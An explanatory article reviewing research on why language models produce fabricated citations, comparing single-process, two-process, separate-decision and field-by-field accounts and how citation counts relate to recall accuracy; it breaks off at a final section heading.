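# Do language models invent citations by the same process that recalls real ones?

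## What is a confabulated citation, and how does a model write one?

A confabulated citation is a reference that a language model presents as real even though it matches no existing work or gives false details about a real one. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. When a user asks one for sources on a topic and it has no web search, it often returns a list in which some references are genuine, some name papers that nobody wrote, and many mix true details with false ones. These references all look alike, so researchers have asked whether the model recalls real references and invents false ones by the same process.

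A reference consists of several fields: authors, title, year, venue (a journal or conference) and often a DOI, a permanent code that links to the publisher's record of the work. In correct recall, a model produces true details from what it learned in training, without a search tool or document. A model can recall one field correctly and still get another wrong.

### One token at a time

A language model handles text as tokens, short strings that may be a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the probability of a whole text as the product of these steps:

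P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given". Suppose a true reference is forty tokens long, the program picks each token at random according to its probability, and the right token has a 98% chance at every step. Multiplying these probabilities gives only about a 45% chance that the whole reference comes out right. A wrong token also stays in the text, and every later token depends on it. Some programs always take the most probable token instead, which makes the output repeatable, but the most probable continuation may still be false.

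Inside the model, each token becomes a list of numbers, and a stack of layers revises that list. The list as it stands at a given layer is the token's hidden state. Every layer has two main parts, and each adds its result to the hidden state. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones: it gives a weight to each position up to the current one and adds in material from their hidden states in proportion to those weights. The feed-forward layer then transforms each token's hidden state separately. Its output is a sum,

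n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + n₃w₃ + …

in which n₁ is the activation of the first neuron, a number that depends on the current hidden state, and w₁ is a list of numbers that the neuron acquired in training. Some researchers read this sum as a kind of memory, as Ferrando and colleagues explain. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the hidden state, and the stronger the response, the more of its own stored list it adds. After the last layer the model turns the final hidden state into one score per vocabulary token, and a function named softmax converts the scores into probabilities.

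Training sets the numbers that stay fixed during this computation. It adjusts them over an enormous body of text to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. A model's "memory" of a paper is whatever effect those adjustments had on the numbers, and the model has no catalogue of papers to consult.

The model computes probabilities and the program picks a token in the same way whether or not the cited paper exists. This is true of everything a model writes, so it doesn't establish whether recalling and inventing citations rely on the same parts of the network.

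The user's request for references contributes a good deal to confabulated citations, because it makes tokens in the format of a reference probable. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, gave ten models the same topics with and without a request for references. The 3,030 answers without the request contained no formal citations. Naser concludes that prompts induce fabrication and that it is not intrinsic to the models. The control doesn't fully support this conclusion, because answers without references cannot contain false ones. It doesn't show where the false content comes from when a user does ask for references.

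### Answering with and without a search tool

When a model has a search tool, the program runs a query and places the records it finds in the model's input, and attention can copy a title or a name from there into the answer. Without a search tool, only training can supply the details. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2026) calls this setting a closed system.

*NitiBench+* (2026), a test of 33 models on Thai law, counts a legal citation as false when the law or the numbered section does not exist. When models had a search tool, the rate of false citations depended on whether they used it. Thirteen proprietary models had rates at or near zero, while Qwen3-8B, one of the small models that seldom or never searched, invented 19.2% of the sections it cited. The best models almost never invented a section even from memory. Scholarly references have proved much harder,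 perhaps because the research literature is far larger than a statute book and other texts constantly repeat a statute's section numbers.

### The kinds of error

Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted 100 false references from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Ansari classified 66 as total fabrications. One credits "John Smith and Jane Doe" with an article on avatars in virtual environments, in a real journal that never published it. Another 27 mixed real and false details. One names a real paper, MuSR, but omits two of its authors, adds someone who did not write it, and lists the wrong conference. Four more had a working identifier that leads to an unrelated paper.

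It helps to distinguish three kinds of confabulated citation when asking where they come from. A wholly invented reference corresponds to no real paper. A reference with false details still identifies one real paper. A blend combines pieces of several real works and describes none of them. Wholly invented references and blends are hard to tell apart. Ansari reserves "total fabrication" for references that share nothing with real scholarship, including the venue, but the avatar reference names a real journal, so 66 is probably too many by that definition.

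What counts as a confabulated citation also depends on the test a researcher applies. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, compare only titles, so a real title with invented co-authors passes as valid. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, found that models that named a real paper often kept its first author and made up the rest. Title matching can also miss a real paper. A 2021 conference paper cited work by Kenny and Keane under a title so shortened that the databases returned nothing, and Xu and colleagues found the real article only by hand.

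Citing a real work for a claim it does not support is a different error. Every bibliographic field may be correct, so checking a database won't reveal the error; someone has to read the work. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes a research assistant built on language models, credits the CiteTracer framework with separating the check that a source exists from the check that it supports the claim. A citation counts as confabulated only if the source does not exist or its bibliographic details are wrong. Topaz and colleagues likewise did not test whether the real papers in their data supported the passages that cited them.

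### An invented marketing paper, piece by piece

Niimi, whose experiments relate a paper's citation count to how accurately a model reproduces it, begins with an example of an invented citation. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, was prompted for recent papers on RFM analysis, a marketing method that ranks customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. It named a paper on RFM and CLV (customer lifetime value) that does not exist. Niimi recognised pieces of three real articles in the citation: a 2007 article by Ravindra Chitturi, Rajagopal Raghunathan and Vijay Mahajan on emotions and product preferences; a 2005 article by Peter Fader, Bruce Hardie and Ka Lok Lee, "RFM and CLV: Using iso-value curves for customer ..."; and a 2013 article by Richard Webber on the history of direct marketing.

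| Field | GPT-4.1's output | Real counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| First two authors | Chitturi, P.; Raghunathan, B. | Surnames from the 2007 article, with wrong initials |
| Last two authors | Sciandra, R.; Sikora, J. | Niimi names none |
| Start of title | "RFM and CLV:" | The 2005 article |
| Rest of title | "Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making" | Made up |
| Journal | Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice | The journal of the 2013 article |
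| Year, volume, issue, pages | 2010; 12(1); 1–10 | Made up |

The false title and the real one from 2005 share only their first four words, "RFM and CLV: Using". The real title continues with iso-value curves, but GPT-4.1 continued with customer data, and each token after that extended a title that nobody had written. The made-up volume and year, 12 and 2010, are roughly consistent with the journal's real numbering, which reached volume 14 in 2013.

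Niimi interprets the output as several real records combined by probability. The evidence comes from comparing the output with the literature, not from examining GPT-4.1 itself, and it is stronger for some parts of the citation than for others. Two uncommon surnames, next to each other in the same order as in a real byline, point to a particular article, and so does the opening of the title. The journal's name is weaker evidence because it appears on every article the journal has published, not just Webber's. For the journal and the numbers, the example doesn't show whether the model blended stored records or made a good guess at what a marketing reference looks like.

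### "Hallucination" and "confabulation"

Most of the literature uses the word "hallucination" for such output. In medicine, a hallucination is a perception of something that is not there. Confabulation is a disorder of memory in which a patient fills a gap with false material, believes it, and has no wish to deceive anyone. A model that answers from memory perceives nothing, so confabulation is the closer analogy, which is the usual reason for preferring that term. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, use it for errors of factual recall, which they study through scholarly references. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, keep "hallucinate" because everyone else uses it. They concede in a footnote that the word is an anthropomorphism, which is also true of "confabulate".

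Neither "hallucination" nor "confabulation" implies intent, since people who hallucinate or confabulate are not lying. Ansari's labels "deception" and "hijacking" are less careful because they suggest intent. They describe how a false reference gets past a reviewer, and the wording of a published reference cannot show whether the model that wrote it had any intention.

"Hallucination" and "confabulated citation" can also differ in meaning. Agrawal and colleagues define a hallucination as text with little or no grounding in the training data, which they distinguish from incorrect text. A false reference can be well grounded if the training data contained it. Ansari gives a possible example from a NeurIPS paper, where a false entry for an article entitled "Neuralrgb-d" matched one already in the first version of another paper word for word. A model may have learned the entry there, though an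 author could also have copied it. Even if a model recalled it perfectly, the reference would still count as a confabulated citation because no such work exists.

Copying of this sort seems to be uncommon. Topaz and colleagues gave models 50 published passages, each with a known false reference removed, and asked for the missing source. The models' titles bore little resemblance to the removed ones (mean similarity was 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1), and the identifiers matched in 0.1% of cases. Some of the false references may have appeared too late for the models to have trained on them, so the test probably understates copying somewhat.

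### How common they are

The best-known figures come from two models that are long out of date. Naser recounts that in 2023 William Walters and Esther Wilder checked 636 references and found that 55% of those from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from GPT-4 were fabricated.

Xu and colleagues tested 13 models, most of them from 2025, on 40 areas of computer science. Of the 331,809 references they could parse, 50.29% had titles that matched no work they could find. Rates ranged from 14.23% for a DeepSeek model to 94.93% for Tencent's Hunyuan. Some runs had online search switched on, so the study did not test memory alone, although search made no consistent difference.

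Topaz and colleagues tested memory more strictly by giving 26 models, with no web search, biomedical passages that each lacked one reference. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that does not appear in any of four indexes. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%, and 31.8% of their responses were right in every citation field that the researchers checked. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time, and 21.3% of the references it did supply were fabricated.

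Such references are much rarer in published papers, because people still choose and check most of what they cite. GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 NeurIPS papers and found the 100 that Ansari classified in 53 of them, about 1%. In biomedicine, Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that rate for the first seven weeks of the year, up from one in 2,828 in 2023.

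Not every untraceable reference comes from a model. Xu and colleagues found one in a 2022 security paper, from a conference held before ChatGPT came out. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. To allow for untraceable references that don't come from models, they took the share without a match before late 2022 as the ordinary error rate and counted only the excess after that. Projecting from data up to August, they estimate 146,932 hallucinated citations for 2025 in the four collections they examined. Their method cannot identify which individual references a model made up.

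## What would it mean for both to share one mechanism?

Researchers who ask whether a model recalls and invents citations by the same mechanism can have any of four things in mind:

- the training objective, which is the quantity that training adjusts the model to improve
- the next-token procedure
- the layers and components that the output depends on
- the computation that those components perform, such as retrieving a stored name or producing a common one

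All of a model's output, true or false, comes from the same training objective and the same next-token procedure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows that training on this objective would lead to errors even if the training text contained none, but the analysis applies to any network design, so it cannot identify which components are responsible.

### "Hallucination is all LLMs do"

Some writers argue that true and false output are the same kind of thing because the same procedure produces both. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote in December 2023 that "hallucination is all LLMs [large language models] do" (quoted in Willison, 2023). He called the models "dream machines" and said that the prompt starts a dream, which people call a hallucination only when the result is factually wrong.

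The Scientific American opinion article *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* makes a similar argument using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of a bullshitter as someone who doesn't care whether what they say is true. On this view, ChatGPT is "bullshitting even when it says true things", because it predicts likely text without checking whether it is true.

Both claims are right about the objective and the procedure, but they don't settle what happens inside the network. A program that prints the product of two numbers one digit at a time could look up small products in a table and calculate large ones, and the printing would look the same in both cases. The Scientific American article goes further and doubts that a chatbot's outputs connect to any internal representation. Next-token prediction doesn't support that doubt. To predict the token after "The Colosseum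 is in the country of", a network needs something that links the Colosseum to Italy, and researchers have found components that do this.

### Shared parts and shared computations

True and false citations share a mechanism in a useful sense if the model's output depends on the same parts in both cases. Passing through the same parts isn't enough, because every layer processes every token. Researchers can test this dependence with an intervention, in which they block, scale or replace some internal values during a run and see how the output changes. They can also break down the final scores. Ferrando and colleagues explain that each vocabulary token's score before the softmax is a sum of contributions from the model's components. These components include attention heads, which gather information from earlier tokens independently of the other heads in the same layer.

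Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, broke down scores this way for short factual prompts, mainly in Pythia-2.8b, a small open model. For the Colosseum prompt, some heads read the subject and raised the scores of things connected with the Colosseum, such as Italy and Rome. Others read the words "country of" and raised the scores of many countries, largely regardless of the subject. A mixed group did both, and the feed-forward layers also raised the scores of answers of the right type. Most of these contributions could not produce the right answer alone, but all of them raised Italy's score. The subject heads raised the scores of words connected with the subject whether or not they were relevant to the question. On the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", for example, one of them raised the score of "basketball".

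Chughtai and colleagues kept only prompts for which the right answer was among the model's ten highest-scoring tokens, so they did not study how false answers arise. Their results do suggest one way, however. If the network had learned nothing about a building, the heads that respond to "country of" would still raise the scores of countries, and the model would output a plausible but wrong country. Correct and wrong answers would both depend on those heads and the final addition, but the subject heads would substantially raise only the correct answer's score. Researchers could reasonably call this one process with a weak input or two processes with one inactive. "Same mechanism" therefore has to be defined before anyone can test it, and the literature suggests four ways to define it.

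### The single-process account

On the single-process account, the same recall process produces both true and false details, and the result depends on how strongly the information is stored. The best evidence from citations is Niimi's finding that accuracy rises gradually with a paper's citation count. Niimi concludes from this that memorisation is "not a binary on/off state". Niimi also found that GPT-4.1 could confuse even highly cited papers if their titles and authors overlapped. Missing information doesn't explain those errors well. Recall seems to have worked but retrieved the wrong record.

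Short factual questions offer a parallel. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, note that "Barack Obama" and "Chicago" often occur together in training text. This link can help a model answer some questions correctly, but it can also lead the model to give Chicago as Obama's birthplace. They call false answers "associated hallucinations" when they depend strongly on what the model has learned about the subject of the question. These errors depended on much the same parts of the model as correct answers did.

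They counted 1,406 of the 8,787 false answers from Meta's LLaMA-3-8B, or 16%, as associated hallucinations. A false answer qualified only if it depended on the subject more than the average correct answer did. Many correct answers would fail that test too, so the share is low partly because the cutoff is strict.

### The two-process account

On the two-process account, recall and invention use different parts of the model, and the model invents when recall fails. Cheang and colleagues give the example of the prompt "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of", which a model with no information about her might complete with "Portland". They call this an unassociated hallucination, a false answer that depends little on the subject of the prompt.

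*Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct support. It sorts short factual completions by how the model probably reached them. An answer counted as exact recall if it was correct, concerned a well-known subject, stayed the same when the question was rephrased, and could not be inferred from a surface cue. It counted as guesswork if it was the right type of answer, such as a city for a birthplace, but changed when the question was rephrased. A third group consisted of stable answers about invented people, where the model could only follow a cue such as a Korean-sounding name.

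They then used causal tracing, which corrupts the model's information about the subject and then restores one internal state at a time to see which ones recover the answer. For exact recall in GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, the important states were in the middle feed-forward layers at the last token of the subject. For guesswork, they were in late layers at the last token of the prompt. The differences were consistent enough for a small classifier to use the tracing results to identify whether a prompt involved exact recall, guesswork, a surface cue or ordinary text with no fact to complete. Its accuracy was 72% to 78% across three models, compared with 25% by chance.

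Another experiment by Saynova and colleagues separated exact recall from guesswork less cleanly. When they blocked attention to the subject, the probability of the answer fell by up to 80% for exact recall and up to 40% for guesswork. The guesses therefore still depended on the subject, as the single-process account would predict for weak information. The researchers also did not compare true answers with false ones. All their exact-recall answers were correct by definition, but a guess can be correct too.

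The order in which models list facts could come from one process or two. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) prompted models for 25 answers to questions with at most 15, such as the colours of the Olympic rings. Pythia-12B almost always gave correct items first, then invented ones, then repeats. Ivgi and colleagues call the later stages "fallback behaviors", which suggests that a new process starts when knowledge runs out. But a single process that produced the items with the strongest stored information first would also put the correct ones first. The study looked only at outputs, so it can't distinguish these explanations.

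There may also be more than two processes. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) compared false answers to ordinary factual questions with false answers to questions that invite a common misconception. When the ordinary questions were answered falsely, the groups of features that handle retrieval stayed active but worked together less well. The misconception errors had a different pattern, which the study attributes to weak monitoring of misleading premises. It concludes that hallucination "is not mechanistically uniform". The continued retrieval activity also fits poorly with a simple two-process account, in which recall fails and something else takes over.

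In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that use a model's hidden states to predict whether its answer is false. When the researchers blocked attention to the key words of the question, some of the probes' predictions changed and others did not. The predictions that changed tended to concern well-known facts. This suggests that signs of an error reach the probes by two routes, but the model could still have produced all the answers by one.

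### The separate-decision account

On the separate-decision account, one process supplies the content and another determines whether the model answers. "Decision" here means only a computation that makes an answer or a refusal more likely. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes a test that fits this account. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Kalai and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July (or 7 March), 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. Each answer had the form of a date, as a good guess should. On this account, the model's fault was giving a date when it should have declined.

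*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) makes the general claim that models must sometimes generate text from learned patterns alone, and that an error occurs when they present such text as if evidence supported it. The paper counts only things like supplied documents, retrieved passages and explicit computation as evidence, so by its definition even a perfectly recalled reference has none when the model has no search tool. This account could explain citations from memory only if the decision to present text as supported depended instead on the strength of the stored information.

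One of Ivgi and colleagues' results suggests that how much a model answers can change without its answers becoming more reliable. Most of the models they tested gave more false items after instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. Llama 3 70B instead stopped early or changed the subject more often and gave fewer items of every kind, but the share of false items among those it gave stayed about the same. If a separate process made it answer less, that process was poor at distinguishing false items from true ones.

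The separate-decision account is compatible with either of the previous two, because it leaves open where the content comes from.

### The field-by-field account

On the field-by-field account, a model produces each field in its own way, so a single reference can mix recall and invention. The best evidence for this account comes from real citations. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, had nine models generate 108,000 computer science references. When asked for 15 references at a time, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct got 40.2% of titles right but only 13.1% of author entries. This gap is hard to explain if each paper has one overall level of memory strength, unless some fields need more strength than others.

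Chen and colleagues also trained a probe on each field of that model's references. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random false item above a random true one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The probes scored 0.81 to 0.92 on their own field but only 0.46 to 0.59 on other fields, so a probe trained on titles was close to guessing on authors or years. This is good evidence that the signs of error differ between fields, but weaker evidence that the errors arise from different processes, since one recall process could leave different traces in a surname and in a year.

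A field-by-field account also has to specify whether each field has its own graded recall process or its own separate processes for recall and invention.

### An illustration with two author names

A calculation with made-up numbers illustrates why the single-process and two-process accounts are hard to tell apart. Suppose a model has to name the first author of a paper, and the only possible surnames are Zhang, which is wrong, and Vaswani, which is right. Zhang is common in computer science, so it has a prior score of 2, before the model uses anything it has stored about the paper, while Vaswani has a prior score of 0. Stored evidence about the paper then adds an amount s to Vaswani's score.

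In a single-process model, the softmax turns the two scores directly into probabilities:

P(Vaswani) = eˢ / (eˢ + e²)

With no stored evidence, s is 0 and the right name has a 12% chance. At s = 1 the chance is 27%, and at s = 4 it is 88%. Only the strength of the evidence changes, not the process. Chughtai and colleagues found a roughly similar kind of addition in the Pythia model they studied, where some attention heads raised the scores of any answer of the right type and others raised the scores of facts about the subject.

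Now take a two-process model and 100 papers. For a share g of the papers, recall succeeds and always gives the right name. For the rest, the model ignores the paper and samples from the prior scores, which gives the right name 12% of the time:

P(right) = g + (1 − g) × 0.12

If g is 0.17, the model recalls 17 names and gets about 10 of the other 83 right by luck, which makes 27 in all. That is the accuracy of the single-process model at s = 1. A suitable g exists for the other values of s as well:

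| Stored evidence s (single process) | Share recalled g (two processes) | Right name, either model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12% |
| 1 | 0.17 | 27% |
| 2 | 0.43 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.69 | 73% |
| 4 | 0.86 | 88% |

Setting the two formulas equal gives g = (eˢ − 1) / (eˢ + e²), which lies between 0 and 1 for every positive s. The two-process model can therefore match any accuracy the single-process model reaches as evidence for the right name grows. A smooth rise in accuracy with citation count, such as Niimi reports, could equally mean that stored information gradually gets stronger or that all-or-nothing recall succeeds for a growing share of papers.

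The two models do differ on individual papers. At 27% accuracy, the single-process model has a 27% chance of being right on every paper, while the two-process model is always right on 17 papers and right only 12% of the time on the others. Asking about each paper many times would distinguish these simple versions. It might not work with real papers, because s would vary from one paper to the next. A single-process model with strong evidence for a few papers and almost none for the rest would produce nearly the same split. Researchers can't choose between the accounts using accuracy alone, so they also need evidence from inside the language model.

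## Are papers that appeared more often in training cited more accurately?

Several studies suggest that they are, although none could count how often a paper appeared in training. Companies seldom publish their training text, so researchers use substitutes, mainly a paper's citation count and the amount of published research on its topic.

### A hundred references from GPT-4.1

Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinate or Memorize?*, used citation counts as a proxy for how often papers appeared in training. Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for five "recent academic papers" on each of 20 computer science topics, such as diffusion models and vision transformers, and supplied a template for author, year, title, journal, volume, number and pages. Niimi then looked up each title in Google Scholar and scored the reference 2 if it was entirely correct, 1 if the paper existed but some details were wrong, and 0 if there was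 no such paper. Of the 100 references, 15 were correct, 68 were partly wrong and 17 named papers that do not exist.

Niimi then split the references at the median citation count, 818. Those above it averaged 1.245 points and the rest 0.725, a gap that chance would rarely produce. These averages fit a more-cited group of 49 references with 61 points in total and a less-cited group of 51 with 37. If so, at least 12 of the 15 correct references were in the more-cited group, but at least 34 of the 49 references in that group contained an error.

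The comparison includes the 17 invented papers, and Niimi does not explain how they were assigned citation counts. If Niimi entered zero, all 17 fell into the lower group and automatically lowered its average. Without them, the lower group would average 1.09 points, and the gap would shrink from 0.52 to 0.16. In that case, 12 of 49 references in the higher group would be entirely correct, compared with 3 of 34 in the lower group. This difference is suggestive, but there are too few references for it to be conclusive.

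A second analysis avoids this problem because it covers only papers that exist. Niimi used Sentence-BERT, a program that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A similarity of 1 means that the model's reference and the true record are practically the same. Similarity rose with the logarithm of the citation count, with a correlation of 0.75, and the fitted line is

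similarity = 0.129 + 0.088 × ln(citations)

Ten times as many citations is therefore associated with a score about 0.20 higher. The analysis covers 81 papers, although the scores imply that 83 existed (15 correct and 68 partly wrong). Niimi does not explain the missing two, but they are unlikely to change such a strong correlation much. A bigger weakness is that a reference can score highly despite several errors. GPT-4.1's reference to a paper called "Mega" scored 0.798 with the wrong co-authors, venue, volume and pages.

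Citation count is also an imperfect substitute for exposure in training. Niimi collected the counts in October 2025, so they include citations made after GPT-4.1's training data ended in June 2024. This matters most for fast-growing topics. Niimi's earlier preprint, *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025), reports low accuracy for two of these, retrieval-augmented generation and LoRA, a method for adapting a trained model with little computation. The sample also contains only papers that GPT-4.1 named itself, so it probably favours papers the model could reproduce easily. The study doesn't test how well the model would reproduce a little-known paper that someone else had picked.

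The prompt required the filled-in template and no other text, which Niimi acknowledges effectively ruled out "I don't know". The model could still leave an entry blank if unsure, and it may sometimes have done so. One invented article, supposedly in an IEEE journal, has no volume or page numbers. The study also tested only one model in one discipline.

### The thresholds at 90 and 1,248 citations

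Niimi argues that GPT-4.1 begins to shift from composing references to recalling them when the cited paper has about 90 citations, and that recall is nearly word for word above 1,248 citations. The two thresholds come from different methods.

To get the lower one, Niimi rescaled the similarities so that the lowest in the sample became 0 and the highest became 1, and then fitted an S-shaped curve:

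rescaled similarity = 1 / (1 + e^(2.360 − 0.523 × ln(citations)))

The curve reaches 0.5 when the exponent is zero. That happens when ln(citations) is 2.360 / 0.523 = 4.51, or about 90 citations. This is also where the curve is steepest when plotted against the logarithm of citations. But every rising curve of this family has a steepest point, so fitting one cannot show that the model changes its behaviour there. The position also depends on the lowest-scoring reference in the sample, because that reference sets the zero. The values of the curve show how gradual the change is:

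| Citations | Rescaled similarity on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.24 |
| 90 | 0.50 |
| 1,248 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 0.92 |

Niimi saw that similarities clustered near 1 once papers had roughly a thousand citations, and set the upper threshold at the lowest citation count in that cluster rather than taking it from this curve. That count comes from a single paper, "Revisiting Deep Learning Models for Tabular Data", which GPT-4.1 reproduced almost perfectly.

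1,248 citations is not a firm boundary. All four faulty references that Niimi analyses in detail are to papers with more citations than that, from 2,613 to 19,612. For one of these papers, "Self-supervised learning: Generative or contrastive", GPT-4.1 gave the right title but none of the right authors.

Niimi also points out that the scores vary less around the fitted line as citations rise, with a variance of 0.039 in the least-cited third of the papers and 0.012 in the most-cited third. Niimi takes this as a sign that recall becomes almost deterministic. Another possible explanation is that similarity cannot go above 1, so scores close to that limit have less room to vary.

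### Which fields become reliable first

In an extended version of the study from 2026, Niimi checked seven fields in each of the 68 partly wrong references. More of the fields were correct for highly cited papers, but some fields improved much more than others:

| Field | Correlation between correctness and log citations |
|---|---|
| Title | 0.60 |
| Co-authors | 0.57 |
| First author | 0.50 |
| Journal | 0.37 |
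| Pages | 0.31 |
| Volume | 0.25 |
| Year | 0.04 |

Some fields became reliable at lower citation counts than others, which the correlations do not show. Titles and first authors improved steadily from fairly low citation counts. Co-authors and journals were nearly always wrong until a paper had about 1,000 citations, and volumes and page numbers stayed unreliable even for famous papers. Niimi's explanation is that people mention a paper's title and first author in all sorts of texts, while the other details seldom appear outside reference lists. If so, one recall process could produce every field and still get some right at much lower citation counts than others.

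The year does not fit this pattern, because its accuracy had no detectable relation to citation count. Niimi suggests that the model rarely recalls a particular paper's year and instead estimates when research on the topic was most active, through "a separate, distribution-level mechanism". If that were right, it would be good evidence for the field-by-field account.

However, the study's design allows simpler explanations. The prompt asked for recent papers, and the template used 2023 as its sample year. In all four faulty references that Niimi analyses in detail, GPT-4.1 gave the year as 2023, although the papers came out between 2020 and 2022. The template also put the year before the title, so when the model wrote the year, only the authors' names identified the paper.

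Leaving out the 15 correct references may also have hidden a relation. All of them had the right year, and at least 12 were in the more-cited group, so accuracy might have risen with citations if they had been included. Niimi gave the opposite impression of the partly wrong references in the earlier preprint, writing that the first author, year and title tended to be strictly reproduced.

### A blended reference to Goodfellow

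Of the four papers whose citation errors are detailed here, the most cited is "Generative adversarial networks", which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published in *Communications of the ACM* in 2020. It covers a method for training image generators that they introduced in "Generative adversarial nets" (2014). GPT-4.1 named the correct journal and most of the real authors, but gave the title as "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives".

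The title begins like that of the 2014 paper, but its ending matches neither paper's title. Niimi links the ending to survey articles on the same method. That ending is also the subtitle of a well-known 2013 article on representation learning by Yoshua Bengio, Aaron Courville and Pascal Vincent, and Bengio is the last author in GPT-4.1's list.

The model also gave a false year, 2023, and a false volume, 66. These two errors are consistent with each other, because the journal's 2020 volume was number 63, so 66 is the right number for 2023. Similarly, GPT-4.1 wrongly placed the paper "Switch Transformers" in the 2023 proceedings of NeurIPS and gave the volume as 36, which is correct for that year. In both cases the model seems to have applied accurate knowledge of a publication's numbering to a false date.

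Niimi calls the Goodfellow error "memory interference" and compares it to a failure in Hopfield networks, a simple model of associative memory. A Hopfield network stores patterns as low points in a landscape. Given part of a pattern, it moves downhill to the nearest low point, which normally completes the pattern. If several stored patterns are very similar, their low points can merge into one that matches none of them. On this reading, the records of similar papers by the same authors merged, and GPT-4.1 produced the mixture. Frequent exposure in training would not prevent this, because it would strengthen all the similar records.

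The comparison has some mathematical support, because Ramsauer and colleagues showed in 2021 that attention can work like a modern form of Hopfield network. But attention draws on the model's input, which held no bibliographic records here. Such records would have to be stored in the model's weights, which Niimi did not examine. Niimi calls the idea "a conceptual analogy rather than a direct mechanistic proof".

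### Familiar and unfamiliar topics

*Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (Linardon, Jarman and colleagues, 2025) compares whole topics instead of individual papers. The researchers prompted GPT-4o for two literature reviews, one general and one on digital treatments, on each of three mental disorders. Major depressive disorder is the best known and most studied, followed by binge eating disorder and then body dysmorphic disorder.

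| Disorder | References | Work does not exist | Real works cited without error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive | 68 | 4 (6%) | 41 of 64 (64%) |
| Binge eating | 60 | 17 (28%) | 26 of 43 (60%) |
| Body dysmorphic | 48 | 14 (29%) | 10 of 34 (29%) |

Depression, the familiar topic, had the smallest share of invented works and the most accurate references to real ones, but the two measures did not change together. The share of invented works rose sharply between depression and binge eating disorder, while accuracy hardly changed. Between binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder, accuracy fell sharply and the share of invented works stayed about the same. Perhaps a model needs different amounts of exposure to find a real paper and to reproduce its details. The data are too thin to establish this, because they come from only six reviews, one for each prompt, and references within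 a review are not independent.

GPT-4o's citations were worse on narrower topics in some cases and better in others. For binge eating disorder, it invented 46% of the references in the specialised review and 17% in the general one. For body dysmorphic disorder, 54% of the citations of real works in the specialised review had no errors, compared with 14% in the general review.

The pattern of errors across citation fields also differed from Niimi's. In its citations of real works, GPT-4o got the author list and the journal wrong 15% of the time each, the year 23%, the volume 30% and the DOI 38%. In Niimi's sample, co-authors and journals were among the harder fields. The order in which fields become reliable may therefore depend on the discipline, the prompt or the model.

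*Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* also reports differences between its ten neurocritical care topics. It presents these differences only as a hypothesis to test, because one expert chose the topics and did not group them by how much evidence exists on each.

Smith and colleagues provide much broader evidence. They prompted 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics, which ranged from subjects with millions of scholarly works to subjects with fewer than 50. An automated system compared each reference with bibliographic databases and combined the results for title, identifier, authors, year and venue into a quality score from 0 to 1. For 16 models of known size, they fitted the formula

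quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

Here P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model, and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic. The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, and α, β and γ are constants fitted to the data. The formula accounts for 60% of the variation in quality. In a simpler straight-line fit, quality was about 0.08 higher for every tenfold increase in the number of works on a topic. In three of the four model families, it was 0.22 to 0.24 higher for every tenfold increase in parameters.

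Smith and colleagues explain the curve by proposing that a network recalls a concept correctly when the concept's signal is stronger than the interference from other concepts. The interference arises because the network has to represent more concepts than it has independent directions for, so the directions overlap, and reading out one concept also picks up traces of others. For random directions in N dimensions, the typical overlap is about 1/√N, or 0.01 when N is 10,000. Repetition in training strengthens a concept's signal, and a larger network reduces the overlap.

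In this version of the single-process account, the same readout gives a true detail when the signal is strong and a false one when interference dominates. But Smith and colleagues tested it only through the models' output, and they acknowledge that other explanations could produce the same curve. They also describe the smallest models as producing "template fabrications rather than noisy recall". If those models fill in a standard format without drawing on any record, something other than weak recall may explain the bottom of the curve.

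### Facts that appear only once in training

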